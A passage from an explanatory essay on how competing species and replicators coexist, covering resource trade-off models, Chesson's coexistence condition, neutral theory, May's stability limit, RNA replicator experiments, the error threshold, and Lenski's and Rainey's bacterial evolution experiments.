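In 2017 Anna Posfai, Thibaud Taillefumier and Ned Wingreen proposed an answer that works without cycles, in *Metabolic Trade-Offs Promote Diversity in a Model Ecosystem*. Each microbe has a fixed budget E for making enzymes and divides it among the nutrients. If it spends a₁, a₂ and a₃ on three nutrients, and each unit of enzyme brings in v₁, v₂ and v₃, its growth rate is

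a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ − m, with a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = E.

When one nutrient is especially rewarding, the types that specialise in it multiply and use it up, which tends to make the rewards equal. Once v₁ = v₂ = v₃ = v, every type grows at the rate Ev − m however it divides its budget, and three nutrients can support any number of types. This requires the mix of nutrients supplied to lie within the range of strategies present. If 90% of the supply is one nutrient and no type spends more than 60% of its budget on it, the rewards cannot become equal, and the types whose budgets are closest to the supply win. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* adds that random fluctuations help coexistence in this model, though they usually endanger it in models of this kind.

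Without migration, this kind of coexistence depends on the budgets being exactly equal. *Spatial ecology of territorial populations* describes simulations of ten species competing for two nutrients in well-mixed conditions. With equal budgets the community was very diverse, but any inequality reduced it to one or two species. The results were different when the species held separate territories. *Effect of resource dynamics on species packing in diverse ecosystems* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for large random communities: where the trade-off is only approximate, the survivors remain fewer than the resources. Steady migration can partly offset this loss of diversity. In *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem*, a model with budgets that varied by about 10% still had more effective species than the exclusion limit would allow, because migration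 kept reintroducing the species that were losing. Richer food supplies reduced the number of effective species.

Real organisms can also change how they spend their budgets. *Evolution of diversity in metabolic strategies* reports that this flexibility tended to reduce diversity in earlier models, perhaps because a flexible type can do the work of several specialists. *Trade-off shapes diversity in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2017) examines a different trade-off, between multiplying fast and competing well, with mutation continually supplying new strains. For some strengths of this trade-off, high diversity lasted for hundreds of thousands of generations, although it occasionally collapsed and usually recovered.

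### Niche differences and fitness differences

Peter Chesson brought these explanations under one condition in *Mechanisms of Maintenance of Species Diversity* (2000). It is easiest to see in the equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed for two competitors. If N₁ and N₂ are their numbers, then

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − a₂₁N₁ − a₂₂N₂).

Here r is a species' growth rate in an empty habitat. The coefficient a₁₁ measures how much each member of species 1 slows the growth of its own species, and a₁₂ measures how much each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1.

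To find out whether both can last, make each of them rare in turn. Without species 1, species 2 settles at N₂ = 1/a₂₂. A few members of species 1 will then increase if 1 − a₁₂/a₂₂ is positive, which means a₁₂ < a₂₂. By the same reasoning, species 2 can increase from rarity if a₂₁ < a₁₁. When both inequalities hold, each species limits its own growth more than it limits the other's, and neither can push the other to extinction. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the condition, so a species can't secure its place merely by multiplying faster in an empty habitat. (Gause's daily removals change this, since a slow species then has more trouble replacing its losses.)

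Chesson rewrote the two inequalities as one. Define the niche overlap ρ and the fitness ratio F as

ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂) and F = √(a₂₁a₂₂ / a₁₁a₁₂).

The overlap compares the harm that species do to each other with the harm they do to themselves. The ratio is above 1 when species 1 is less sensitive to competition overall. Multiplying and dividing the two expressions gives ρF = a₂₁/a₁₁ and ρ/F = a₁₂/a₂₂. Both must be below 1, so both species persist when

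ρ < F < 1/ρ.

The range is wide when the overlap is small, so even very unequal competitors can coexist. It shrinks to nothing as the overlap approaches 1, leaving only near-equals able to coexist. "Fitness" here means a fixed measure of competitive ability, not the growth rate, which becomes equal for the two species once they reach equilibrium together.

Suppose each species limits its own growth with strength 1, species 2 limits species 1 with strength 0.5, and species 1 limits species 2 with strength 0.8. The steady state requires N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 1 and 0.8N₁ + N₂ = 1, which gives N₁ = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and N₂ = 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33. If disease nearly wiped out species 2, the survivors would start to recover at 20% of their highest growth rate, because 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the effect of species 1 on species 2 were 1.1 instead of 0.8, a few members of species 2 among a full population of species 1 would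 have a growth rate proportional to 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and they would die out.

| Effect of 2 on 1 | Effect of 1 on 2 | Overlap ρ | Ratio F | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.26 | Both persist, since F is below 1/ρ = 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 1.48 | Species 1 alone, since F is above 1/ρ = 1.35 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.04 | One species alone, depending on starting numbers |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither has an advantage at any proportion |

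When each species harms the other more than itself, whichever gains an early lead keeps it. Small accidents at the start can therefore decide which species wins, as may have happened among some of Park's beetles.

Competition leaves one type when all types depend on the same limiting factor, mix freely and face steady conditions for long enough. Many types can coexist when each one, as it becomes common, limits its own growth more than its competitors' growth. Different foods and different predators have this effect. Changing seasons also have it if types can store their gains, and cycles that the types themselves generate can have it too. Chesson called these mechanisms stabilising. He used "equalising" for mechanisms that only make competitors more similar in fitness. Equalising mechanisms make coexistence easier where some niche difference already exists, but they don't give a type an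 advantage when it is rare.

### Near-equals and chance

In *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography* (2001), Stephen Hubbell modelled the extreme case in which competing species are exactly equal. He had studied tropical forests where hundreds of tree species grow side by side, all needing light, water and much the same soil. In his theory, every tree has the same chances of dying, reproducing and spreading, whatever its species. When a tree dies, the offspring of a random neighbour or an immigrant replaces it. Common species leave more offspring in total, but only because they have more trees.

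The number of trees of each species then drifts at random, and without new arrivals only one species eventually remains. In a simple model of a closed forest with J trees and two equally common species, the average time until one disappears is about 0.69J generations. With generations of 50 years, that is about 35,000 years for 1,000 trees and 35 million years for a million trees. Hutchinson had similarly calculated that even a rare alga, with only one individual per litre in the top metre of a square kilometre of lake, would take over a million years to reach a 1% risk of extinction by chance alone.

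Near-equality therefore delays the loss of diversity without preventing it. In Hubbell's theory, diversity can stay high only because new species keep forming and replace those that vanish. The number of species may stay steady while all the original species are slowly replaced. The delay also depends on the species being almost exactly equal. In that forest of a million trees, a species with an advantage of one part in ten thousand grows from half the forest to 99% in about 46,000 generations, far sooner than drift would eliminate either species.

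The main argument for Hubbell's theory was that it closely reproduced the observed pattern of a few common tree species and many rare ones. But Jérôme Chave, Helene Muller-Landau and Simon Levin found in *Comparing Classical Community Models* (2002) that simulated communities produced similar patterns with and without niche differences. A good fit to the pattern is therefore weak evidence that the species are equal.

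In *The Importance of Niches for the Maintenance of Species Diversity* (2009), Jonathan Levine and Janneke HilleRisLambers tested more directly whether niche differences maintain diversity, using annual plants from California. They calculated from field measurements how fast each species' population would grow if it gained nothing from being rare. The rates differed by several orders of magnitude, enough for rapid exclusion. They then sowed some plots each year to match those rates, and let the plants in other plots reproduce with their niche differences intact. After two generations, Shannon diversity was more than 50% higher in the plots where niche differences still operated. Rainforest trees may be much more evenly matched than these annuals, and this result doesn't rule that out.

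Neutral drift can also occur in a community that has stable niches. In the trade-off model of Posfai and colleagues, many different mixtures of types keep the nutrients in balance, and nothing restores a type that becomes rare. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics lead to functionally robust and redundant communities* describes a model in which microbes also feed on one another's by-products. In this model, individual strains come and go, but the proportion of microbes consuming each nutrient settles at a predictable value.

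### Do large communities fall apart?

A condition that lets two species coexist doesn't guarantee that a hundred can. Suppose each of 99 species limits its own growth with strength 1 and the growth of every other species with strength 0.5. Each settles at a population of 0.02, for a total of 1.98. One more species of the same kind can still enter, because its initial growth is proportional to 1 − 0.5 × 1.98 = 0.01. If the newcomer is 2% more sensitive to the others, its initial growth is proportional to 1 − 0.51 × 1.98 = −0.01, and it fails, though it would have entered easily against a single rival. Coexistence in a crowded community therefore requires much smaller differences in fitness than coexistence between two species, even when the overlap between each pair is the same.

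In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972), Robert May studied what happens when the interactions themselves vary at random. He began with S species at a steady state, each of which would return to its usual numbers at a rate of 1 if the others did not react. Any given species affects another with probability C, and the strengths of these effects average zero with a standard deviation of σ. For large S, the community almost certainly returns to its steady state after a small disturbance if

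σ√(SC) < 1,

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is greater than 1. With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.2, the limit is 125 species. Many ecologists had believed that complexity made communities stable, and May's result put the burden of proof on them.

Real communities are not random, as May stressed. In *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2012), Stefano Allesina and Si Tang calculated how the limit changes with the type of interaction. If interaction strengths follow a normal distribution, the limit in the example rises from 125 species to about 950 when every interaction is between a predator and its prey, and falls to about 47 when the interactions are an even mixture of competition and mutual benefit. Predator-prey interactions tend to correct themselves, since more predators mean less prey and then fewer predators.

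An unstable steady state also doesn't mean that species will vanish. May's calculation describes how a community responds to a small disturbance, not where it ends up, and Huisman and Weissing's simulated algae coexist while their numbers fluctuate indefinitely. May's starting point is also unlike the history of any lake or forest, where species arrive over time and those that don't fit disappear. The resulting community has been selected from all the combinations that could have formed. Its species can be numerous and stable even though most of those that ever arrived are gone.

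## Do bare replicators always reduce to the fastest copier?

Species in a lake or a forest can coexist partly because they live in different ways. Strands of RNA, the chain-like molecule in which some viruses store their genes, have far fewer ways to differ. An enzyme can copy them in a test tube, without any cell. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to strands that only had to multiply as fast as possible.

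They took RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and added it to a solution containing RNA's four building blocks and purified replicase, the enzyme that copies the virus's RNA. After 20 minutes at 35°C, they moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture to a new tube with fresh enzyme and building blocks but no RNA. They made 74 such transfers. A type of strand had to multiply 12.5-fold between transfers to keep up its numbers. After the first 13 reactions they shortened the interval to 15 minutes, and later to 10, 7 and then 5, to favour the strands that finished copying first.

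After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, strands of the original length had disappeared, and by the 74th, the remaining strands were 83% shorter than the original. When strands were plentiful, the enzyme made 2.6 times as much RNA per minute from the short type as from the original. Since each short strand was 17% as long, new strands appeared about 15 times as fast.

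*Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) reports that the RNA shrank from 3,600 bases to 550. Some later accounts, including *Viruses and Evolution*, say that it shrank to 218 bases in 74 generations. The experiment had 74 transfers, which covered many more than 74 generations because each 12.5-fold increase between transfers takes about 3.6 doublings.

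In nature, a Qβ strand cannot produce new viruses without its genes for coat proteins and part of the replicase. In the tube, no strand needed a coat, and the enzyme copied strands whether or not they carried the replicase gene, so the genes only made copying slower. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final strand had lost all three of the original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. Copying sped up by more than the roughly sixfold gain expected from shortening alone, so Mills and colleagues inferred that the strand had also come to interact more efficiently with the enzyme. Random fragments of the viral RNA could not complete a copy.

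Thirty years later, a similar experiment with different enzymes began with a 220-base piece of the HIV genome. Two shorter strands, of 48 and 54 bases, appeared after two transfers and displaced the original over the next thirty.

Strands could evolve to copy faster without getting shorter. Levisohn and Spiegelman cut one building block to 1% to 2% of its usual concentration and, after 50 transfers, obtained a strand that doubled every 1.16 minutes under the harshest shortage, compared with 1.81 minutes for an earlier fast strand. The two strands had the same length and almost the same composition. Another series of transfers, with a chemical that interferes with copying, produced a strand that doubled in 2.0 minutes when the chemical was present, compared with 4.1 minutes for its ancestor.

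Separate tubes with different conditions can therefore preserve different types. But the strand that evolved under scarcity also copied faster than the earlier strand in the ordinary mixture, and when any of the other three building blocks was scarce. If Levisohn and Spiegelman had mixed the two strands in one tube, probably only one would have lasted.

### When replicators must make their own enzyme

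Spiegelman's tubes contained no bacteria to infect and no compartments to keep strands apart. He also added fresh enzyme with every transfer, even after the strands could no longer help make it. Norikazu Ichihashi and his colleagues built a system in which RNA multiplies in tiny water droplets in oil and must supply the working part of its own replicase, the enzyme that copies it. The droplets contain the machinery that *E. coli* bacteria use to make proteins, so a strand with the replicase gene can direct the machinery to make the enzyme.

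Copying errors sometimes delete that gene. The resulting short strands are parasites, since they multiply only by using enzyme made from complete strands, called hosts. (Similar parasites have evolved among computer programs.) In one large, well-mixed tube, parasites could crowd out their hosts and stop all copying. Droplets limit the damage because a parasite in a droplet without hosts cannot multiply, while hosts in other droplets keep multiplying.

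In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) followed such a population for 240 rounds, starting from a single type of host. In each round they incubated the droplets for five hours, diluted them fivefold with fresh ones, and stirred them so that droplets merged and split. By the end there were three lineages of hosts and two of parasites. Until round 190, the evolved host lineages fluctuated between undetectable levels and nearly 100% of all hosts. After that, each stayed above 3%. Two more runs, started with the population from about a third of the way through the first run, also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites, though with different mutations.

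To find out which enzymes copied which strands, Mizuuchi and colleagues let one host make its enzyme while they withheld a building block that copying requires. They then supplied the building block, stopped further enzyme production and added a second type of RNA. Near the end of the experiment, the enzyme of one host, B, copied all five types of RNA. The enzymes of the other two hosts, A and C, mainly copied their own type and one of the parasites, which could use any of the three enzymes. The other parasite depended on B.

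When the researchers mixed purified strands of the five types, C soon disappeared, but the other four persisted for at least 22 rounds. C may have depended on another strand that they had not isolated. They then simulated the removal of each of the other four:

| Type removed | Types that tended to disappear as a result |
|---|---|
| Host A | Generalist parasite |
| Host B | Specialist parasite |
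| Specialist parasite | Host A |
| Generalist parasite | Host B, then the specialist parasite |

The parasites let hosts A and B coexist even though all the strands drew on the same building blocks, as predators did for competitors in Hutchinson and MacArthur's analysis. Without the specialist, which attacked only B, B outcompeted A because it copied slightly faster and resisted the generalist better. A won when the generalist was absent, because only B still had a parasite.

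The laboratory evidence for this balance is weaker than the evidence from simulations. Mizuuchi and colleagues confirmed in droplets that the specialist disappeared without B, but in the other three tests the missing strand soon reappeared through contamination or new mutations. Fifty rounds of rough stability also cannot rule out slow exclusion. A type whose abundance relative to the others fell by 10% each round would end at about 0.5% of its starting ratio, but one that declined by 1% each round would still be at about 60%.

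A follow-up study, *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, simulated small networks under many combinations of copying rates. A host with one parasite, or two hosts with one parasite, could persist over a wider range of rates than two or three hosts without parasites. The copying rates of the strands isolated from the earlier experiment fell within that range. Parasites can therefore allow a second host to persist, provided they do not destroy the first.

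Compartments can even reverse the trend towards shorter strands. Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, began with two cooperating RNAs, one carrying the replicase gene and the other a gene for a metabolic enzyme. A longer strand carrying both genes evolved, although it took longer to copy. Linked genes stay together when a droplet splits, whereas separate strands can end up in different droplets without their partners. If the linked strand replaces both original strands, both genes survive in one type of RNA instead of two.

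DNA replicators can also keep such genes. In *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell*, DNA carrying the genes for its own copying proteins multiplied inside artificial membranes and gained useful mutations within ten rounds.

### How growth slows as a type becomes common

Replicators can coexist without parasites if each type slows its own growth enough. The equation dx/dt = a xᵏ describes their growth, where x is a type's abundance and a is its copying rate. The same equation describes returns to scale when x is an actor's resources. Growth is exponential when k is 1. When k is 1/2, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of abundance, which chemists call parabolic growth.

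In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski pointed out that certain short strands that copy themselves without an enzyme grow in this way. A new copy sticks to its template, and neither can serve as a template until they separate. Single strands pair up at a rate proportional to the square of their number, while pairs separate at a rate proportional to the number of pairs. When these rates balance, the number of single strands is proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. If nearly all strands are in pairs, quadrupling the total number of strands only doubles the rate of copying.

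Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, compared the consequences of different growth laws. Suppose that an outflow keeps the total abundance constant by removing the same fraction φ of every type per unit of time. With parabolic growth, the abundance of type i changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ√xᵢ − φxᵢ.

At a steady state, √xᵢ = aᵢ/φ, so each type's share is proportional to the square of its copying rate. If one of two types copies twice as fast as the other, they settle at a ratio of 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%, whatever their starting shares. The slower type survives because growth per strand, a/√x, increases as a type becomes rare. Eörs Szathmáry called this outcome the "survival of everybody".

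For any k below 1, the final ratio is (a₁/a₂) raised to the power 1/(1 − k). Coexistence can therefore be very lopsided when growth is close to exponential:

| k | Result when one type copies twice as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% and 20%, from any starting shares |
| 0.9 | 99.9% and 0.1%, from any starting shares |
| 1 | The faster type takes everything |
| 2 | The faster type wins only if it starts with more than a third |

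The last case can arise when copying requires two members of a type to meet, so growth per strand rises as the type becomes more common. A newcomer that starts at 0.1% of the population then loses even if its copying rate is 100 times as high, because 100 × 0.001 is less than 1 × 0.999. Increasing returns can protect an early leader in a market in much the same way.

The square-root formula exaggerates when it predicts that every type survives, because it makes growth per strand infinite as a type approaches zero. In reality, a rare strand seldom meets a partner to pair with, so it multiplies at a fixed maximum rate. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, noted that parabolic growth requires a high enough concentration. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, modelled single strands and pairs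 separately and found that a type disappears if its maximum rate is below the outflow that the other types can sustain.

One of their examples has ten types with top rates between 1.24 and 2.59. All ten can coexist if the total concentration is high enough. But suppose the strands of the type with a top rate of 2.00 no longer pair up again after separating, so that it grows exponentially. At high concentrations it multiplies until the outflow equals its own rate, and the four types with lower top rates die out. The other five survive, but any further increase in total concentration goes entirely to the exponential type, so their shares shrink towards zero and chance may eventually eliminate them. Pairing probably gave slower strands little protection in Spiegelman's tubes, where most of the final product was single-stranded.

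For types to coexist, pairing also has to hold back a type's own members more than its competitors. If two types are so similar that their strands pair with each other as readily as with their own kind, the faster one still wins. In *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024) simulated ten types whose strands could sometimes pair across types. With 10,000 strands and a tenfold difference between the fastest and slowest copying rates, an average of 5.6 types survived. In a similar run with equally sticky strands but no pairing across types, all ten survived. More types also survived in larger populations. When the fastest type copied 2.8 times as fast as the slowest, 4.4 types survived among 1,000 strands and 8.7 among 100,000.

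The two models give different results for the effect of resources, but in both, types lose protection when pairing does less to limit their growth. Paczkó and colleagues found that a very low supply of building blocks could leave a single type. In that case, the number of strands falls, which leaves fewer of them to pair up. Kovács and colleagues found that more abundant building blocks usually reduced diversity. Their model holds the total number of strands constant, so extra building blocks speed up copying relative to pairing.

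Some ecologists have proposed slower-than-exponential growth as an answer to May's limit on large communities. Kovács and colleagues objected that such growth does not guarantee coexistence unless each species limits itself more than it limits the others, which is essentially Chesson's condition. They also called the evidence for such growth in living species controversial.

### The error threshold

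In all these competitions, selection can preserve a type only if enough of its copies are accurate. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate they must be. Suppose the best sequence has L bases and each base has a probability μ of being miscopied. The probability of a perfect copy is then Q = (1 − μ)ᴸ, or about e^(−μL). If the best sequence copies at rate A and its mutants at rate B, it persists only when QA is greater than B. Its length must therefore satisfy

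L < ln(A/B) / μ.

Szilágyi and colleagues consider an error rate of 1% realistic for copying without efficient enzymes. At that rate, a sequence that copies 2.7 times as fast as its mutants can have at most about 100 bases. Copying 100 times as fast as them would raise the limit only to 460 bases, while reducing the error rate to 0.1% would raise it from 100 to 1,000.

Below the threshold, the best sequence makes up (QA − B)/(A − B) of the population. With a tenfold advantage, its share is 44% if half the copies are perfect, 11% if a fifth are, and zero if a tenth are. Past that point only mutants remain. A count of distinct sequences might then show high diversity, even though the population has lost the one sequence that did something useful.

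The growth law also affects this limit. In an idealised, infinitely large population with parabolic growth, Paczkó and colleagues found no error threshold, because the best sequence multiplies faster per strand as it becomes rare. But in simulations of finite populations with ten types, each ten bases long, raising the error rate from 1% to 15% per base reduced the average number of surviving types from 6.5 to 1.6. Paczkó and colleagues also found that the sharp threshold disappears even with exponential growth if mutants can mutate back into the best sequence.

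Eigen's limit creates a puzzle about the origin of life. Early replicators would have needed a long genome to encode an accurate copying enzyme, but they could not have maintained a long genome without such an enzyme. Dividing the information among several short strands would make each easier to copy, but the strands would compete, and the fastest would eliminate the rest. Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle, a ring in which each strand helps copy the next.

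A ring of this kind is vulnerable to parasites that accept help without passing it on, and to mutants that help the wrong member, cutting others out of the ring. On a surface, rings can form spiral patterns that push parasites to the edge, but the mutants that cut members out still spread. A ring also grows faster than exponentially, so once one is established, even a better ring has difficulty replacing it. Szilágyi and colleagues concluded that the hypercycle does not work and that researchers should abandon it.

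More accurate copying can also allow selection to preserve longer sequences and smaller advantages. A sequence that copies only 1% faster than its mutants could not maintain even a single base at an error rate of 1%, but it could maintain nearly 10,000 bases at one error per million. However, Eigen's condition concerns only the best sequence and its mutants. If growth is exponential and all types depend on the same resource, a second type that copies slightly more slowly will still disappear, however accurately it copies itself.

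## What happened when microbes competed for thousands of generations?

Unlike Spiegelman's RNA strands, bacteria make their own copying machinery and change their surroundings as they feed. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a liquid where the supply of glucose, a sugar, limits growth. According to *Ex Uno Plures*, classical models of large asexual populations predict only brief diversity in such a simple environment, because each better mutant should in turn replace all the others.

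Lenski describes the routine in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a flask of fresh liquid. The cells multiply a hundredfold, use up the glucose and stop growing until the next transfer. That growth takes about 6.6 doublings, so each year adds some 2,400 generations. The bacteria reproduce asexually, and the flasks contain no working viruses or stray rings of DNA that could carry genes between cells, so all variation comes from new mutations. The populations have now passed 80,000 generations, according to the review *Simulating the host niche* (2026).

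Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive, so a bacterium can compete directly with its own ancestor. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (2026) describes the test. Researchers mix evolved and ancestral cells in equal proportions, grow them together for one daily cycle, and count both at the start and the end. If the evolved cells go from E₀ to E₁ and the ancestors from A₀ to A₁, the relative fitness is

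w = ln(E₁/E₀) / ln(A₁/A₀).

For example, if the evolved cells multiply 164-fold and the ancestors 36-fold, w is 1.42. The test measures fitness against one opponent in one mixture, and the result may differ with another opponent or when one type is rare.

### Parallel gains

All twelve populations became fitter. Their gains slowed but had not stopped after 50,000 generations, although the environment stayed the same. The cells also roughly doubled in size.

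Many of the same genes changed in separate flasks. In a 2017 talk, *Dynamics of Adaptation and Genome Evolution in a Long-Term Experiment*, Lenski counted 57 genes with parallel changes, but only ten of them had any changes that matched at the level of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Mutations in different genes can also have similar effects. The LTEE, the experiment's website, describes a mutation in a gene called *spoT* that altered the activity of many other genes in one population. Another population lacked this mutation, so some other mutation must have had a similar effect there.

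The populations diverged in some ways. Six of the twelve acquired defects in copying or repairing DNA that sharply raised their mutation rates. *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations* (Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek, 2026) found that the influence of chance had also diverged between the two populations studied. Cells in one population varied more in how many descendants they left, so a new beneficial mutation there was about half as likely to survive its first generations as in the other.

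### Coexisting lineages

A flask's average fitness can rise whether it contains one lineage or several. For *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from frozen samples of all twelve populations. They examined about 1,440 samples and tracked every mutation that reached at least 10% of a population in two or more samples, as the science writer Alexander Markov explains in *Evolution in an unchanging environment* (2017).

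Sequencing a whole population yields DNA fragments from many cells, so it does not directly show which mutations occur together. Because mutations in the same genome rise and fall together, Good and colleagues used these shared histories to assign mutations to an original stock or to one of two later branches, called clades. In at least nine of the twelve populations, two clades coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, or about four years. The true number could be higher, because the method would have missed any lineage that never reached 10%.

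Nearly equal fitness is an unlikely explanation for the clades' coexistence. A constant advantage of 1% per generation would reduce the weaker of two equally common clades to 1% of the flask within about ten weeks. The weaker clade would still make up at least 1% after 10,000 generations only if the advantage were below 0.05%. Chance alone would not quickly eliminate either of two exactly equal clades, because the effective population is about ten million. But both clades kept acquiring beneficial mutations, and any of these could have upset that balance.

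The clades might instead have kept pace with each other by luck, each gaining a new beneficial mutation just as the other pulled ahead. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* considers this unlikely because mutations spread through a single clade much faster than either clade displaced the other. A shorter experiment, reported in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* (2013), gives clearer evidence against luck. A mutation quickly spread through one of two lineages, then stopped gaining ground in the population as a whole, even though no new mutation had appeared in the other lineage to stop it. The most likely explanation is that the lineage's advantage shrank as it became more common.

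When Good and colleagues published their results, researchers had demonstrated such an advantage for rare types in only one of the nine populations. In most of the others, researchers had inferred ecological coexistence from the timing of mutations.

### Waste as food

*Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* (2024) reports that researchers discovered by accident that two lineages coexisted in that population. They noticed because one lineage, which they named L, formed large colonies and the other, S, formed small ones.

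Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, explained how both types could last. Cells that grow faster on glucose rely more on fermentation and cannot avoid releasing acetate, a by-product that still contains usable energy. They also take longer to start growing on acetate once the glucose has run out. A slower-growing type can therefore survive by switching to acetate sooner.

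The slower type's advantage depends on how many fast cells are producing acetate. Suppose the fast type has a fitness of 1, and the slow type has a fitness of 0.9 plus 0.2 times the fast type's share. The slow type's fitness is 1.08 when 90% of the cells are fast, so its share grows, but 0.92 when only 10% are fast, so its share shrinks. The two types balance when each makes up half the population. This meets Chesson's condition that each type must be able to increase when rare, although the researchers add only one limiting food to the flask.

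L gradually encroached on the foods that S used, yet the two coexisted for more than 30,000 generations. In *Rediversification following ecotype isolation reveals hidden adaptive potential*, Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if one type disappeared by isolating the other and letting it evolve alone. It consistently split into two types again, and each had an advantage when rare. The replacement resembled the missing type in several growth traits but differed in how it behaved and survived after food ran out. Samples taken more than 30,000 generations apart split again in similar ways, so there seems to be room for a second type even after the particular lineage filling that role disappears.

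In another flask, a variant that could feed on citrate evolved after about 31,000 generations. The growth medium had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it when oxygen is present. None of the other eleven populations had evolved such a variant after almost 60,000 generations.

The citrate users were more capable competitors, but they did not immediately eliminate the non-users, partly because they released substances that helped the non-users survive. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, found that these substances were succinate, fumarate and malate, and that both types evolved to grow on them. The population had gone from one limiting resource to at least five, some of which both types used.

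Turner and colleagues reported in 2015 that this coexistence ended after more than 10,000 generations, when the non-users disappeared. But when the team restarted the population from earlier frozen samples, the non-users survived in every repeat, so the researchers suspected that a rare laboratory disturbance had caused the extinction. An accident can eliminate even a type with a secure niche, and in a closed flask no outside population can reintroduce it.

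### How common is an advantage when rare?

In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the L and S lineages and the citrate users to beneficial mutations from the experiment's early generations. They mixed pairs of strains in different proportions and measured their fitness. In about 80% of pairs, fitness depended on how common each strain was, and in most competitions a mutant's advantage declined as the mutant spread.

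An advantage that shrinks as a mutant spreads does not guarantee coexistence. If the mutant gains 5% per generation when it is rare and still gains 2% when it is nearly universal, it still takes over, but more slowly. If the gain falls steadily from 5% to a loss of 1%, the mutant stops spreading when it reaches about 83% of the population. Ascensao and colleagues showed that closely related bacteria often affect each other's success, but this does not mean that 80% of pairs would coexist.

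They also found several sets of strains for which tests against a common opponent did not correctly predict the result of direct competition. In an earlier review, *Experimental Studies of Evolutionary Dynamics in Microbes*, Cvijović, Nguyen-Ba and Desai had judged such cases relatively rare in microbial experiments, at least within the measurement limits of the time. The new evidence makes a single ranking from least fit to fittest less reliable, even in a flask Lenski designed to keep ecology simple.

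### Still and shaken flasks

Lenski's bacteria took thousands of generations to split into lasting lineages. In 1998 Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano showed that another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, could diversify in days if its environment had several places to live.

Rainey and Travisano started each population from a single type with smooth colonies and grew it in a small vessel of nutrient broth. When they left the vessels still, many new forms appeared within three days. Most belonged to one of three groups. Smooth cells lived in the broth, "wrinkly spreaders" formed a mat at its surface, and "fuzzy spreaders" favoured a third part of the vessel. When they shook identical vessels continuously, which mixed the contents and removed these separate habitats, they found no diversity of colony types.

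Rainey and Travisano also tested whether stillness preserved the new forms or only helped them appear. They let ten populations diversify for a week, then used each to start two new ones, one still and one shaken. Diversity remained high in the still vessels and fell rapidly in the shaken ones. After a week, they took samples from the shaken vessels and left them still, and diversity returned.

The researchers then introduced each type into a population of each of the other types, where it was outnumbered by about 100 to 1. The rare type increased in five of the six combinations. Fuzzy cells could invade smooth ones but not wrinkly ones, so their survival in the full community seemed to depend on the balance between the other two types.

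The mat explains part of this balance. Wrinkly cells stick together at the surface, where they get more oxygen than cells in the broth below. As they become more common, the mat grows heavier until it sinks, destroying the habitat that gave them this advantage.

In later experiments with a complex mixture of foods, *P. fluorescens* also diversified in shaken vessels, where the new types used the foods differently. Kassen, Llewellyn and Rainey (2004), in *Ecological constraints on diversification in a model adaptive radiation*, varied both the food supply and the rate of disturbance and found the most diversity at intermediate levels of each, so more food does not always mean more types.

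Physical separation can also change which traits win. Van Raay, Stolyar and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution with private resources reverses some changes from long-term evolution with public resources*, moved bacteria from Lenski's experiment into droplets, where cells no longer shared their glucose with the whole population. In the shared flask, the bacteria had become better competitors but produced fewer cells from the available food. In droplets, they evolved towards producing more cells again. Many of the new mutants released less carbon as waste and took up glucose slowly, which would have been a disadvantage in the flask. Separation therefore protected efficient cells, but it also reduced the waste carbon that might have supported a second type.

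### Many ways to adapt to heat

Twelve populations are too few to show how many routes evolution can take. In *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012), Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues grew 115 populations of *E. coli* for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, the highest temperature at which populations could persist in their medium. All started from one strain that had already adapted to the same medium at 37°C.

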